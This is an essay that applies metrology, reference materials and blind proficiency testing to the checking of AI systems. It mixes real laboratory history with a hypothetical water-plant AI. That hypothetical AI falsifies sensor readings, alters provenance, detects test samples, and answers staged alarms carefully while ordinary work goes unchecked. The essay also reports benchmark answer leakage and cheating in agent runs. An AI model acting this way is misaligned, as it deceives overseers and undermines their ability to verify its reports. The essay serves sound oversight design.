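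This uncertainty budget covers the whole chain at one kilogram. Only the first contribution is a real value, and the others are invented but plausible.

| Link | Contribution (mg) | Combined so far (mg) | Doubled (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus value | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| National standard | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Calibration laboratory's best weight | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.11 |
| Laboratory's working weight | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
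| Test weight that a technician takes to the shop | 5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Shop scale | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |

The shop scale adds a lot of uncertainty, mainly because its display moves in steps of two grams. When it shows one kilogram of apples, the reading is accurate to within about 1.2 grams.

The combined uncertainty can only grow, because each link adds the square of its own uncertainty to the sum, and squares are never negative. A laboratory can reduce its own contribution by repeating its measurements and averaging them, but it can't reduce the uncertainty it inherits from its reference weight, because an error in that weight affects every repetition equally. Over many links, the uncertainty builds up. NIST can compare two one-kilogram weights to within a few parts in a billion, but getting from one kilogram down to one milligram takes a long series of comparisons, and by the end the uncertainty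 is a few parts in ten thousand.

The budget also shows that a better Kibble balance would not help the shop, because practically all of the shop's uncertainty comes from its own scale.

### A chain for a sentence

A similar chain for an AI's statement would link the statement to a record, the record to an instrument, and the instrument to a calibration. It would also have to name who can change each of these.

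| | "Chlorine stayed above 0.5 mg/L overnight" | "The new code passes all its tests" |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Stored readings | Log of the test run |
| Instrument | Chlorine analyser | The set of tests |
| Calibration | Comparison with a reference solution | Proof that the tests fail on code with known faults |
| Custodian | Whoever can edit the readings, change the settings or supply the solution | Whoever can edit the tests or the log |

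The custodian is an addition to the vocabulary's definition, which covers what the documents must contain but not who could have altered them. The usual division of work makes this gap worse. Under NIST's policy, whoever provides a result must support the claim that it is traceable, and the user must assess that support. If an AI provides the result, it would also assemble the evidence for it, so a health officer would need to get at least the calibration records from someone else.

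As in the shop, the largest uncertainty is probably in the last link, where the AI turns a record into a sentence. For a chlorine level, the town can easily remove this link by having a simple program copy the number from the record into the report. That wouldn't protect the record, but the officer would no longer depend on the AI to quote it correctly. For software, the largest uncertainty is more likely to be in the calibration, because a set of tests that has never failed on faulty code may be unable to detect faults.

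### Correcting an AI judge with a sample graded by people

Many statements aren't backed by an instrument. Suppose that over a year the AI at the water plant dismisses 2,000 low-chlorine alarms as sensor faults, each with a short explanation. The health officer can't investigate them all, so an AI judge compares each explanation with the plant's records. It accepts 1,800, or 90%.

The closest existing practice to calibration is to have people grade a random sample and use their grades to correct the judge. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Engineers investigate 100 of the alarms, chosen at random. The judge had accepted 91 of these explanations, but the engineers accept only 82. They reject 11 that the judge accepted, and accept two that it rejected. The average difference between the engineers' grades and the judge's is (2 − 11)/100 = −0.09, which gives:

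corrected mean = judge's mean + average (human − judge) difference = 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81

The judge graded all 2,000 explanations, so the uncertainty comes only from the sample of differences. Their standard deviation is about 0.35, and dividing it by √100 gives a standard uncertainty of 0.035. Doubling that gives a range of 74% to 88%. The AI was probably wrong about roughly 380 alarms, while the judge's own figure implied 200.

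The judge contributed little, even though it agreed with the engineers on 87 of the 100 alarms. Most of that agreement was on explanations that were easy to accept. The engineers' grades alone would have given 82%, plus or minus 7.7 percentage points. Adding the judge's 2,000 grades narrows the margin to 7.0 points, about as much as having the engineers investigate 21 more alarms. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests checking the squared correlation between the judge's grades and people's. A judge is worthwhile if this is at least 0.4, at which point adding its grades is like having about 1.5 times as many human grades. A judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. In this example the squared correlation is 0.24.

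Arawjo also found that the correction is needed even when agreement is high. Researchers often check that a judge agrees well with people and then compare two systems using only the judge's grades. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of finding a difference that did not exist was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. For most measures of agreement, the risk fell to its intended level only above 0.99. A likely reason is that an accurate judge makes few random errors, so even a slight preference for, say, longer answers produces a statistically significant difference. The corrected tests kept false findings close to the intended rate.

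The method needs enough human grades and a random sample. Arawjo's software gives no results with fewer than 15 grades, because the correction becomes unreliable. An AI could undermine the second requirement. If the plant's AI knew in advance which 100 alarms the engineers would investigate, it could take care to explain those correctly. Without the 11 explanations that the engineers rejected, the average difference would be +0.02, and the correction would raise the judge's 90% to 92%. The officer should therefore draw the sample only after the AI has submitted its explanations, on a computer that the AI cannot reach.

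The engineers' grades have the same role as the old cylinder, because the method treats them as correct by definition. If the engineers read only the plant records that the judge read, and the AI has altered those records, both will accept the same false explanations and the difference between their grades will be zero. For an independent check, the engineers would have to examine the sensors. People who checked a judge of the OpenAI agents by rereading the agents' transcripts would have seen the same altered outputs as the judge.

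### Facts without a unit

Every institute accepts the same definition of the kilogram, but no comparable definition exists for "the code is secure" or "the summary is fair". Possolo and colleagues show that this difficulty arises even in simple counting. If a technician examines 100 white blood cells and finds 63 of a type called neutrophils, that count cannot be traceable to the International System of Units alone, because the system does not define a neutrophil. The technician also needs a standard for what counts as one, such as a varied collection of images with a description of the identifying features.

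The same applies to counts of AI misbehaviour. The audits of the Cybench hacking puzzles reported very different rates of cheating, partly because the auditors defined it differently. A shared collection of example transcripts, including borderline ones, would make such figures easier to compare. Each figure would be traceable to that collection, as a mineral's hardness is traceable to ten reference minerals. But a community has to agree on the examples first, and new models may cheat in ways the collection does not include.

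Facts that are not numbers can still have a stated uncertainty. Possolo and colleagues give the example of a position in a DNA strand that has a 93% probability of being adenine, with the remaining 7% divided among the other three bases. When NIST certified a plant material as *Ginkgo biloba*, it used a scale with four confidence levels, and it certifies an identity only at the highest level. An AI could report its findings in the same form, though someone would need to check its stated confidence against cases with known answers.

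### What measurement institutes propose for AI

The UK's national measurement institute, NPL, wants to apply these methods to AI. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* proposes tracing data and processing throughout the life of an AI system, attaching an uncertainty to its outputs, and providing standard datasets for testing. NPL argues that national measurement institutes are suited to this work because they are independent of the companies. It would leave the continuing certification of AI systems to regulators and specialised organisations, and rely on partners for expertise on social effects. The proposal is weakest at the start of the chain, because NPL does not identify a reference for an AI's answers equivalent to the Planck constant for mass. Without an agreed reference, records of where the data came from can document how a result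 was produced but cannot calibrate it.

White, Neumann and colleagues (2025), from five national institutes, make the same distinction in *Provenance information in metrological traceability*. Provenance is the history of a piece of data, including who produced it and what happened to it, while traceability also requires calibrations and evidence for the stated uncertainties. They propose attaching provenance to calibration certificates in a form that computers can read, using an existing web standard that links objects, activities and the people or software responsible. At present, a laboratory near the bottom of a chain usually can't see what happened further up and relies on accreditation, in which outside assessors regularly examine each laboratory's competence. So far the proposal is a conceptual model with one worked example.

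*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, also calls for complete provenance. King considers science a favourable field for AI because "nature is honest", meaning that an experiment may be noisy or hard to interpret, but the physical world isn't trying to deceive anyone. This is also why the chain for mass works. Silicon atoms do not behave differently during a key comparison, and the institutes have little to gain from a false result. When an AI reports its own experiments, however, it could misreport what the instrument measured.

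Traceability documents a chain of calibrations but does not protect it from tampering. Suppose the AI at the water plant adds a constant 0.3 mg/L to every reading after the technician has calibrated the analyser. The certificate is genuine and the reference solution was the right strength. The uncertainty budget still shows 0.05 mg/L, because it covers drift, noise and rounding but not someone changing the setting. More detailed provenance would help if the control system recorded the change somewhere the AI could not edit, but if the AI also writes the provenance, it can leave the change out. Nuclear inspectors, who cannot assume that the people they inspect are honest, protect their equipment and records with tamper-evident seals.

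The most useful part of the worked example by White and colleagues is a second measuring system. An institute measures the same object with its primary standard and with a separate control standard, then repeats both measurements much later. If the primary standard has drifted, the two sets of results will no longer agree. The institute uses this comparison to find accidental faults, but the comparison would also expose a deliberate change to the primary system, as long as whoever made the change could not also reach the control standard.

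## Reference materials: checking a laboratory with a known answer

An instrument with complete calibration records can still give wrong results for the samples it measures in daily work. A direct way to check is to measure a sample whose content someone else has already established, which chemists call a reference material. Leech (2000), in *The Economic Impacts of NIST's Cholesterol Standards Program*, defines it as a material whose properties are uniform and well established enough to calibrate an instrument, assess a method or assign values to other materials. A certified reference material also has a certificate giving a traceable value and its uncertainty.

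Blood cholesterol is a well-documented case in which small errors matter. US guidelines have long classed results as borderline from 200 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and high from 240. A laboratory that reads 5% too high reports 247 for a patient whose true level is 235, and a doctor may then prescribe drugs that the patient doesn't need.

### How a vial of serum gets its certificate

NIST's *Standard Reference Material 1951c* (2023) is the certificate for a set of four vials of frozen human serum, the liquid that remains after blood clots. Two vials have low cholesterol and two have a level close to the 240 cut-off.

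To make the reference serum, a contractor let donated blood clot for four hours, cooled the serum and measured each donor's cholesterol to decide which donations to combine. It put one millilitre in each vial and froze the vials at −70 °C, all within 50 hours of the first donation. A buyer tests only a few vials, so they must all be alike. NIST sampled vials from across the batch and found no trend with the order in which they were prepared. The cholesterol level must also stay the same for years. NIST first issued the certificate in 2013, continues to monitor the material, and now gives the values as valid until April 30, 2030. The values become void if the user stores the serum improperly, for instance at −20 °C for more than a week.

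NIST and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) both measured the serum's cholesterol by isotope dilution mass spectrometry. A chemist mixes a known amount m of cholesterol made with heavier atoms into the serum and measures the ratio R of ordinary to heavy cholesterol. The serum originally contained an amount Rm. If some of the mixture is lost during purification, the same fraction of both kinds is lost, so R doesn't change. The method is too slow and expensive for hospitals, but chemists have studied its errors thoroughly.

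The certified values are 152.44 ± 1.78 and 241.41 ± 2.80 mg/dL, with about 95% confidence. The certificate also lists two results that NIST does not certify, 154.6 and 244.8 mg/dL, from an older chemical method that CDC uses as its reference. These are about 1.4% higher, so the "known answer" depends slightly on who established it.

### How far the disagreement fell

Hospitals use many kinds of analyser. GAO's *Cholesterol Measurement* (1994), a report by the investigative arm of the US Congress, counted 166 test systems from 45 manufacturers. NIST and CDC therefore did not try to make every laboratory use the same method. In the system they helped build, CDC checks its reference method against NIST's method and materials, and it also checks a small network of reference laboratories. These laboratories help manufacturers calibrate the products hospitals use.

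The network laboratories have to agree with CDC within 1%. According to *A reference method laboratory network for cholesterol* (2000), they did so 97% of the time in the late 1990s, and their average deviation was 0.01%. Working through manufacturers also benefits hospitals that never join a CDC programme, because they buy the same calibrated supplies.

GAO reports that results for the same material varied between laboratories by 23.7% in 1949, 18.5% in 1969, 11.1% in 1980 and 6.2% in 1986. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Lipid Standardization in the United States* (Hoerger, Wittenborn and Young, 2011) reports that variation among laboratories using the same method fell from 5.2% in 1985 to 2.2% in 2009.

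Hoerger and colleagues consider this improvement clear but are uncertain how much of it came from the reference programmes. Most of the fall came before 1987, when NIST and CDC developed their first frozen serum material, although NIST had sold pure cholesterol since 1967. Laboratories also moved to better chemicals and automated machines.

The laboratories could also have agreed more closely while sharing an error. The best evidence against this comes from 2000 to 2006, when CDC measured the test samples with its own method. The average deviation of the hospital methods from CDC's values fell from 1.2% to 0.7%, so the laboratories were close to the reference as well as to each other.

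### Accurate laboratories that looked wrong

A reference material is commutable if measuring methods respond to it as they do to real samples. Processing can destroy this property. Pooling, freeze-drying and additives alter the rest of the serum, which chemists call the matrix, and some analysers react to the difference. What a test finds is then roughly a sum:

error on the material = error on patients' samples + matrix effect

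In *Matrix effects on proficiency testing materials* (1993), Naito, Kwak and colleagues separated laboratory error from error caused by the test material. They studied 112 laboratories of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, all of which had already measured fresh serum to within 3% of CDC's reference values. Each laboratory received fresh serum and processed test material by overnight mail and measured both three times in a single run. Results for the fresh serum were accurate, but six of the eight main instrument groups had statistically significant errors on the processed material.

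| Instrument group | Matrix effect | Reading if the true value is 200 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont Dimension | −8.9% | 182 |
| Beckman CX4, CX5, CX7 | −5.5% | 189 |
| Kodak Ektachem | +4.4% | 209 |
| IL Monarch | −3.1% | 194 |
| Baxter Paramax | −2.4% | 195 |
| Technicon SMAC, RA | +1.3% | 203 |
| Hitachi/BMD | +0.4% (not significant) | 201 |
| Abbott Spectrum | −0.3% (not significant) | 199 |

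Federal rules at the time allowed an error of 10%. A DuPont laboratory that read patients' samples only 2% low would have read the processed material almost 11% low and failed. A laboratory that read patients' samples 9% high would have reported 199 for a true 200 and passed. Comparing each laboratory only with others that use the same instrument avoids the false failures, but it also hides any error that the whole group shares.

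A table in CLN, a magazine for clinical laboratories, gives a more extreme example for vitamin D. On one processed sample, laboratories using one method averaged 120 nanograms per millilitre and those using another averaged 51. On fresh frozen serum, the first group averaged 24 and the second 30. The processed sample made the first method appear to read more than twice as high as the second, although it read lower on real serum.

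Using such a material for calibration is worse, because the error carries over into patients' results. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* describes an international virus standard that measured about 2.5 times too low when diluted in whole blood. A laboratory that adjusted its instrument to give the correct value for the standard would then report patients' whole-blood results about 2.5 times too high.

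Fresh frozen serum avoids most of this, and it can reveal real faults. GAO describes a study in which 997 laboratories measured both a frozen serum pool and a freeze-dried sample. After exclusions, the average of 900 results on the frozen serum was within 0.1% of the reference value. But 13 of the 37 combinations of instrument and chemicals were off by more than 3%, some high and some low, so their errors didn't show in the average.

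For its frozen serum, NIST relies on a large study of an earlier batch. The study found no significant differences between that batch and fresh, unpooled serum on most major systems. *Experiences and challenges for EQA providers in assessing the commutability* points out that organisers of laboratory tests may need samples with disease-level concentrations for several hundred laboratories, which is more than they can easily get from unprocessed blood.

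### Coding tasks that differ from real coding

An overseer could check an AI in the same way, by mixing tasks with known answers into its real work. The overseer learns something from this only if the AI performs on those tasks as it does on the rest and can't obtain the answers.

SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of AI coding, appears well suited to this because its 500 tasks are real past faults in open-source programs. For each task, the model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its own repair satisfies hidden automatic tests.

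METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the results of automatic tests with the judgement of the programs' maintainers on AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to the code. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI contributions and would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests. The blind review also included repairs written by people, which the projects had already accepted. These known answers let METR adjust for maintainers who reject good work.

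METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the agents can do because, unlike human developers, they had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejection rate may be out of date. The more lasting problem is that the gap may vary between models. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, reports that the rejected share ranges from half to two thirds, depending on the model. The benchmark would still rank models correctly if they all lost the same share, but if the share varies, a model can score higher than another on the test and be worse at the job, as happened with the vitamin D methods.

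Turning real work into a test item changed it, much as freeze-drying changes serum. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that open-source projects write their bug reports for people, who often discuss them at length before agreeing on a fix. The automated tests check for that particular fix. A benchmark that keeps the tests but omits the discussion can therefore fail a different but equally good fix.

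OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In one, the tests called a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so any repair that used another name failed. The flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so even if all the others were sound, a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

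### When the answers are within reach

The flawed tasks also helped to show when a model had already been trained on an answer, which is likely if it gives one it could not have worked out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from the program's release notes. An overseer could deliberately include a few such tasks, as chemists include blank samples to detect contamination.

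OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used a second model to check for leaks and reviewed the strongest cases by hand. The results show that the models had seen some of the material in training, but not how much this raised their scores. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of the flawed tests and the exposed answers, and urged other developers to do the same.

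A model can also find answers during the test. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in some runs of BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions that require long searches of the web. Anthropic corrected the scores on March 6, 2026, after an improved search for cheating found cases the first one missed. For a single agent, Anthropic marked three more answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic also reran 11 questions from a separate run by a team of agents. The model still got eight right, and the team's score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

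The two corrections happen to be the same size, 0.24 percentage points. Had Anthropic marked all 11 of the team's answers wrong, as it did with the single agent's three, the team's score would have fallen to 85.94%, and its lead over the single agent would have been 2.2 points instead of 2.8. Rerunning is fairer to the model, but a comparison should use the same rule for both. Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent setting, so the lower-scoring single-agent settings may still include leaked answers.

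The effect on these scores was small, and looking up an answer at least leaves a trace in the transcript, while remembering one from training may not. Developers can keep test questions behind passwords and filter them out of training data, but this only works if everyone who handles the questions is careful. OpenAI recommends having experts write tasks privately and trained people grade the results. That costs more, and each question still becomes less secret with use. Overseers may have to treat good questions as supplies that get used up, like the vials of serum a laboratory tests.

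The values for NIST's serum are public too. A dishonest laboratory could read 152.44 off the certificate and report it without opening the vial. The certificate is for laboratories that want to find their own errors. For its outside checks, CDC sends samples without revealing their values, as *CDC's Lipids Standardization Program* (Ritcher, 2019) describes.

### Known answers at the water plant

To test how the AI at the water plant explains low-chlorine alarms, engineers could cause 60 alarms themselves, so that they know the right explanation for each. They could cause some by disconnecting a sensor and others by actually lowering the chlorine in a closed-off pipe. If the AI explains all 60 correctly, its error rate on such alarms is probably below 5%, because an AI with a 5% error rate would explain all 60 correctly less than one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

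The AI's results on staged alarms may not hold for real ones. When engineers checked 100 real alarms, they accepted only 82 of the AI's explanations. If it explains all 60 staged alarms correctly, those alarms are probably either easier than real ones or recognisable as tests. A town would need to compare the two results, as Naito and colleagues did for fresh and processed serum, before relying on staged alarms alone. Old alarms that engineers have already investigated would be more realistic, provided the AI has no record of what they found.

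The chlorine analyser needs a test of its own. The health officer can bring a bottle of water with 0.20 mg/L of chlorine and run it through the analyser. The officer can also spike the plant's water, which means adding a known amount of chlorine, here 0.40 mg/L, and seeing how far the reading rises. The two tests detect different faults:

| | Correct analyser | AI adds 0.30 to every reading | AI doubles every reading |
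|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle with 0.20 mg/L | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Plant water with 0.15 mg/L | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| The same water after the spike | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| Rise caused by the spike | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The spike misses the added constant because the constant is in the readings both before and after, so it cancels out. The bottle catches both changes. However, the spike can show whether something in the plant's own water weakens the analyser's response, and the bottle can't because it contains purified water. Unlike cholesterol at −70 °C, chlorine fades in storage, so the officer should measure the bottle with an independent kit just before using it.

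A correct result shows that the analyser was working when the officer tested it. If ordinary wear is the only concern, two correct results a week apart are also good evidence that it worked on the days between, because sensors usually drift slowly. But an AI that controls the settings can change them in a second and then change them back, so the next day's readings could be false even after a perfect test.

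Testing at unpredictable times helps catch falsified readings. If the AI falsifies the readings in 10% of hours and the officer brings the bottle at 20 randomly chosen hours, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The chance falls to almost zero if the AI can tell when the bottle is connected, for example from a brief drop in flow through the sample line, and reports the true readings until the officer has left.

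## Blind samples and the testing of medical laboratories

A laboratory can buy a certified serum, measure it and not report a bad result, so doctors and regulators also need a check run by someone else. In proficiency testing, an outside body sends the same samples to many laboratories, withholds the correct values until all of them have reported, and then scores each one. ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, expects accredited laboratories to take part wherever a suitable scheme exists and their risks call for it (ILAC, 2024).

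### From the vial to the score

The scheme's provider prepares a batch of material, divides it into vials, and checks that the vials are alike and will stay stable long enough. It sends them to all the laboratories at about the same time and sets a deadline. After the deadline, it compares each laboratory's result with the assigned value, the value it treats as correct. A laboratory with a bad score has to find the cause and fix it, and it can lose the right to perform the test if it fails repeatedly.

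The provider can set the assigned value by adding a known amount of the substance, using a certified reference material, or asking expert laboratories to measure the samples. It can also average the participants' own results.

The international standard for scoring is ISO 13528, *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison* (2022). Its most familiar score is z:

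z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value, and σ is the standard deviation that the scheme allows among competent laboratories. By convention, a score beyond 2 in either direction is a reason to look for a cause, and a score of 3 or more requires corrective action. If competent laboratories' errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, about 5% of their scores will fall beyond 2 by chance, but only about 0.3% will fall beyond 3.

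Another score, E_n, takes account of how accurate the laboratory said it was:

E_n = (x − X) / √(U_x² + U_X²)

U_x and U_X are the expanded uncertainties (twice the standard uncertainties) of the result and the assigned value. A score between −1 and 1 is satisfactory because the two stated uncertainties can then explain the difference.

Suppose a provider tests five laboratories that measure chlorine in water. Chlorine fades, so couriers deliver all the bottles on the same morning. The provider prepared the water to contain 0.50 ± 0.02 mg/L of chlorine and set σ at 0.05 mg/L.

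| Laboratory | Result (mg/L) | z | E_n | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 ± 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Satisfactory |
| B | 0.56 ± 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Satisfactory |
| C | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 1.2 | 2.1 | Accurate enough, but overconfident |
| D | 0.38 ± 0.15 | −2.4 | −0.8 | Inaccurate, but realistic about it |
| E | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 3.6 | 3.3 | Must correct its method |

B and C reported the same number, but C claimed more accuracy than it had. Scoring on E_n alone would reward vagueness, since a laboratory that stated an uncertainty of ±1 mg/L could hardly fail. For the same reason, an overseer would want to score an AI on both its accuracy and its stated confidence.

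Several rounds can reveal an error that is too small to detect in one round. A laboratory that scores 1.5 four times in a row passes every time. But if its errors were random, with a standard deviation of σ, the average of four scores would have a standard deviation of only 0.5. An average of 1.5 is three times that, so the laboratory almost certainly reads too high.

### When most laboratories share an error

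Suppose next month the provider saves money by using the participants' average as the assigned value. The water again contains 0.50 mg/L. Laboratory E has repaired its instrument, but the other four have bought calibration solution from the same faulty batch and now read about 0.15 mg/L too high. The five results average 0.616 mg/L.

| Laboratory | Result (mg/L) | z from the true value | z from the participants' average |
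|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.66 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.65 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.63 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.0 | −2.3 |

Laboratory E, the only one with the right answer, is now the only one to get a warning. Statistical methods that discount outliers would make E's score worse, because E is the outlier. Without E, the average would be 0.645 mg/L and E's score would be −2.9.

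ISO 13528 allows averages of this kind but states that an assigned value independent of the participants is generally better. US rules for medical laboratories, published in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, also allow either. For identifying bacteria, the correct answer is the one given by at least 80% of ten or more referee laboratories or by at least 80% of all participants. If neither group reaches 80% agreement, the provider may leave the sample ungraded. This protects laboratories from unfair marks, but it probably also removes some of the hardest samples from the score.

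An overseer who grades an AI judge by the majority vote of other AI judges takes the same risk as the provider in the example, because such judges share many of their errors.

### What US law requires

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) require every US medical laboratory that does more than the simplest tests to join an approved scheme. A non-profit organisation or a government body must run the scheme, and it may not change the results that laboratories submit.

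eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty* requires at least five samples, three times a year, for most of the substances it covers. A result is acceptable if it falls within a fixed distance of the target. Total cholesterol must be within 10%, and glucose within 8% or 6 mg/dL, whichever is larger. Many limits became stricter on January 1, 2025. Westgard's *2025 CLIA Acceptance Limits for Proficiency Testing* shows the limit falling from 10% to 8% for albumin, a blood protein, and from 30% to 20% for the enzyme amylase. The University of Iowa notes that the same revision added 29 substances to the list and removed five.

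A laboratory normally needs four acceptable results out of five to pass, but for blood groups it needs all five. Late results score zero. A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, faces sanctions, although the first time this happens the regulator may order training instead.

With only five samples per round, proficiency testing finds very bad laboratories quickly but can take a long time to find mediocre ones. If a laboratory has a 20% chance of getting each sample wrong, its chance of passing a round is 0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 74%. Its chance of failing at least two of the year's three rounds is only about 17%.

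The rules on conduct are stricter. Staff must test the samples along with their regular work, using the usual people and methods and the same number of repeats as for patients. The analyst and the laboratory's director sign a statement that staff did so. Nobody may discuss the results with another laboratory, or with another site of the same laboratory, until the deadline has passed. A laboratory also may not send its samples elsewhere for a test that it is certified to do itself. If it does so intentionally, the regulator may revoke its certificate for at least a year. A laboratory that receives someone else's test sample must report it.

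These rules require laboratories to act as if they did not know which samples were tests. But the staff usually do know, because the samples come by post from the scheme's provider. The main evidence that the samples were treated normally is the staff's own signatures.

### Two laboratories and one supervisor

Some laboratories have broken the ban on consultation. *Medicos Para La Familia* (2019), a decision by a judge at the US health department's Departmental Appeals Board, describes one case. Medicos was a laboratory on the first floor of an office building in Memphis, Tennessee. The same doctor had founded another laboratory on the second floor, and the two shared staff and were connected by a stairwell. In March 2015 both received test samples from the same scheme. Each laboratory's analyser printed that laboratory's name on its results, and the printout Medicos submitted had the name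 of the laboratory upstairs.

The regulator, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), revoked Medicos's certificate, cancelled its approval for Medicare payments and fined it $75,000 ($3,000 for each of 25 improper referrals). Medicos replied that it had bought a new analyser and given the old one to the laboratory upstairs. Medicos said staff had reprogrammed the name but the machine had never left the first floor, so its supervisor believed he was using Medicos's own machine.

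The judge did not need to settle which machine had done the work, because the defence admitted that the supervisor had tested samples for both laboratories and submitted both sets of results. The judge reasoned that if staff at different laboratories may not even discuss their results, one person may not produce results for both. Handing over the samples knowingly and voluntarily was enough to make the referral intentional, whether or not the supervisor knew the rule.

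Milder forms of consultation also spoil the test. In another case before the HHS Departmental Appeals Board, CMS noted that a laboratory had compared and averaged its results with another's before reporting them. If one laboratory's result is 12% too high and the other's is 6% too low, the average is 3% too high, and both pass a 10% limit that the first should have failed. In 2009 a federal appeals court considered the case of Wade Pediatrics, which had checked its answers on two tests with another laboratory. Judge Gorsuch wrote that "sharing answers defeats the purpose of the exercise", and the court upheld the loss of Wade's certificate.

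### What disguised samples revealed

A ban on consultation does not stop a laboratory from taking special care with a sample it knows to be a test. The best-known evidence on this is *Crisis in Drug Testing*, a CDC study that Hansen, Caudill and Boone published in JAMA in 1985. Methadone clinics, which treat heroin addiction, send their patients' urine to laboratories to be tested for drugs. CDC prepared urine samples, some with drugs and some without, and the clinics submitted them as if they came from patients. The study covered 13 laboratories, which served 262 clinics.

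The error rates varied enormously between laboratories:

| Drug | Missed when present (best to worst laboratory) | Reported when absent (best to worst laboratory) |
|---|---|---|
| Barbiturates | 11–94% | 0–6% |
| Amphetamines | 19–100% | 0–37% |
| Methadone | 0–33% | 0–66% |
| Cocaine | 0–100% | 0–6% |
| Codeine | 0–100% | 0–7% |
| Morphine | 5–100% | 0–10% |

For four of the six drugs, at least one laboratory missed every sample that contained the drug.

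Laboratories appeared much more accurate in open tests, where they knew that a sample was a test but not which drug it contained. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that open tests usually showed 90% to 95% accuracy among about 350 laboratories in one voluntary programme. In another, 465 laboratories averaged 94.9%.

The difference between the two sets of figures overstates the effect of disguise. The open programmes tested different laboratories, which had volunteered, and only about half of the country's drug-screening laboratories had enrolled in one. The ranges from the CDC study also highlight the worst laboratories instead of the typical one. Some of the failures had little to do with care, because laboratories often could not detect drugs at the concentrations their contracts specified. Hansen and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the laboratories took greater care with samples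 they knew to be tests. That conclusion seems sound, but the study is a poor guide to the size of the effect in other fields, or in drug testing today.

### How a known test changes the result

*A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (2025), a paper from veterinary toxicology, describes one reason laboratories do better on open tests, which it calls the averaging problem. A laboratory that measures each ordinary sample once may measure a test sample several times and report the average.

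Taking extra measurements of test samples can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a laboratory's single chlorine measurements have a standard deviation of 0.06 mg/L, and the scheme accepts anything within 0.10 mg/L of the true value. About 10% of its ordinary results would be unacceptable. If it averages four measurements of the test sample, the standard deviation halves to 0.03 mg/L and only about 0.1% of its test results would be unacceptable. The laboratory has not cheated by copying an answer, but its score reflects more precise measurements than its customers receive.

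The veterinary paper also describes the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to behave differently when they know someone is evaluating them. It mentions laboratories that stopped their other work and recalibrated their instruments when test samples arrived, though it calls this evidence anecdotal. In forensic science, *Blind testing in firearms* (2022) points out that open tests differ from real cases in packaging and paperwork, and that scholars have found many open tests too easy. The US National Academy of Sciences recommended blind testing for forensic laboratories in 2009.

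An AI could do the equivalent of averaging by reasoning for longer or making more attempts on any task it judges to be a test. This is easier to check in an AI than in a laboratory, because the computers that run the model can record how much text it generates for each task and store the record where the model cannot alter it. The overseer can then compare the amounts for staged and ordinary tasks.

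### The cost of a convincing disguise

The usual objection to blind testing is that it costs too much and is hard to organise. In an open scheme, one provider can post identical boxes to hundreds of laboratories. A blind scheme needs a real customer willing to submit the samples, a plausible patient or case, and a way to keep the invented result out of genuine records.

The samples also have to resemble real ones chemically. *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (Davis, Hawks and Blanke, 1988) describes a pilot scheme with 50 commercial laboratories. The researchers started with drug-free human urine, added drugs to some of it at concentrations typical of casual use, and left the rest as blanks. Blanks are needed to distinguish a careful laboratory from one that reports drugs in every sample.

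The objection is fair, but it doesn't rule out blind testing. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe a programme in Houston that covers six sections of a crime laboratory, from toxicology to fingerprints. Before starting, they had to study how evidence reaches each section so that the invented cases would look real. These cases test the whole process, including how staff receive evidence and write reports, whereas an open test mainly checks the analysis.

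Houston runs these cases in addition to the open tests that its accreditation requires. This seems sensible, because open samples are cheap enough to compare many laboratories, and a smaller number of blind ones can show whether the open results are representative. But Houston's own quality staff create and submit the blind cases, so the programme depends on the laboratory's management wanting to know the answer. An outside body would be more independent but would find it harder to submit a convincing case.

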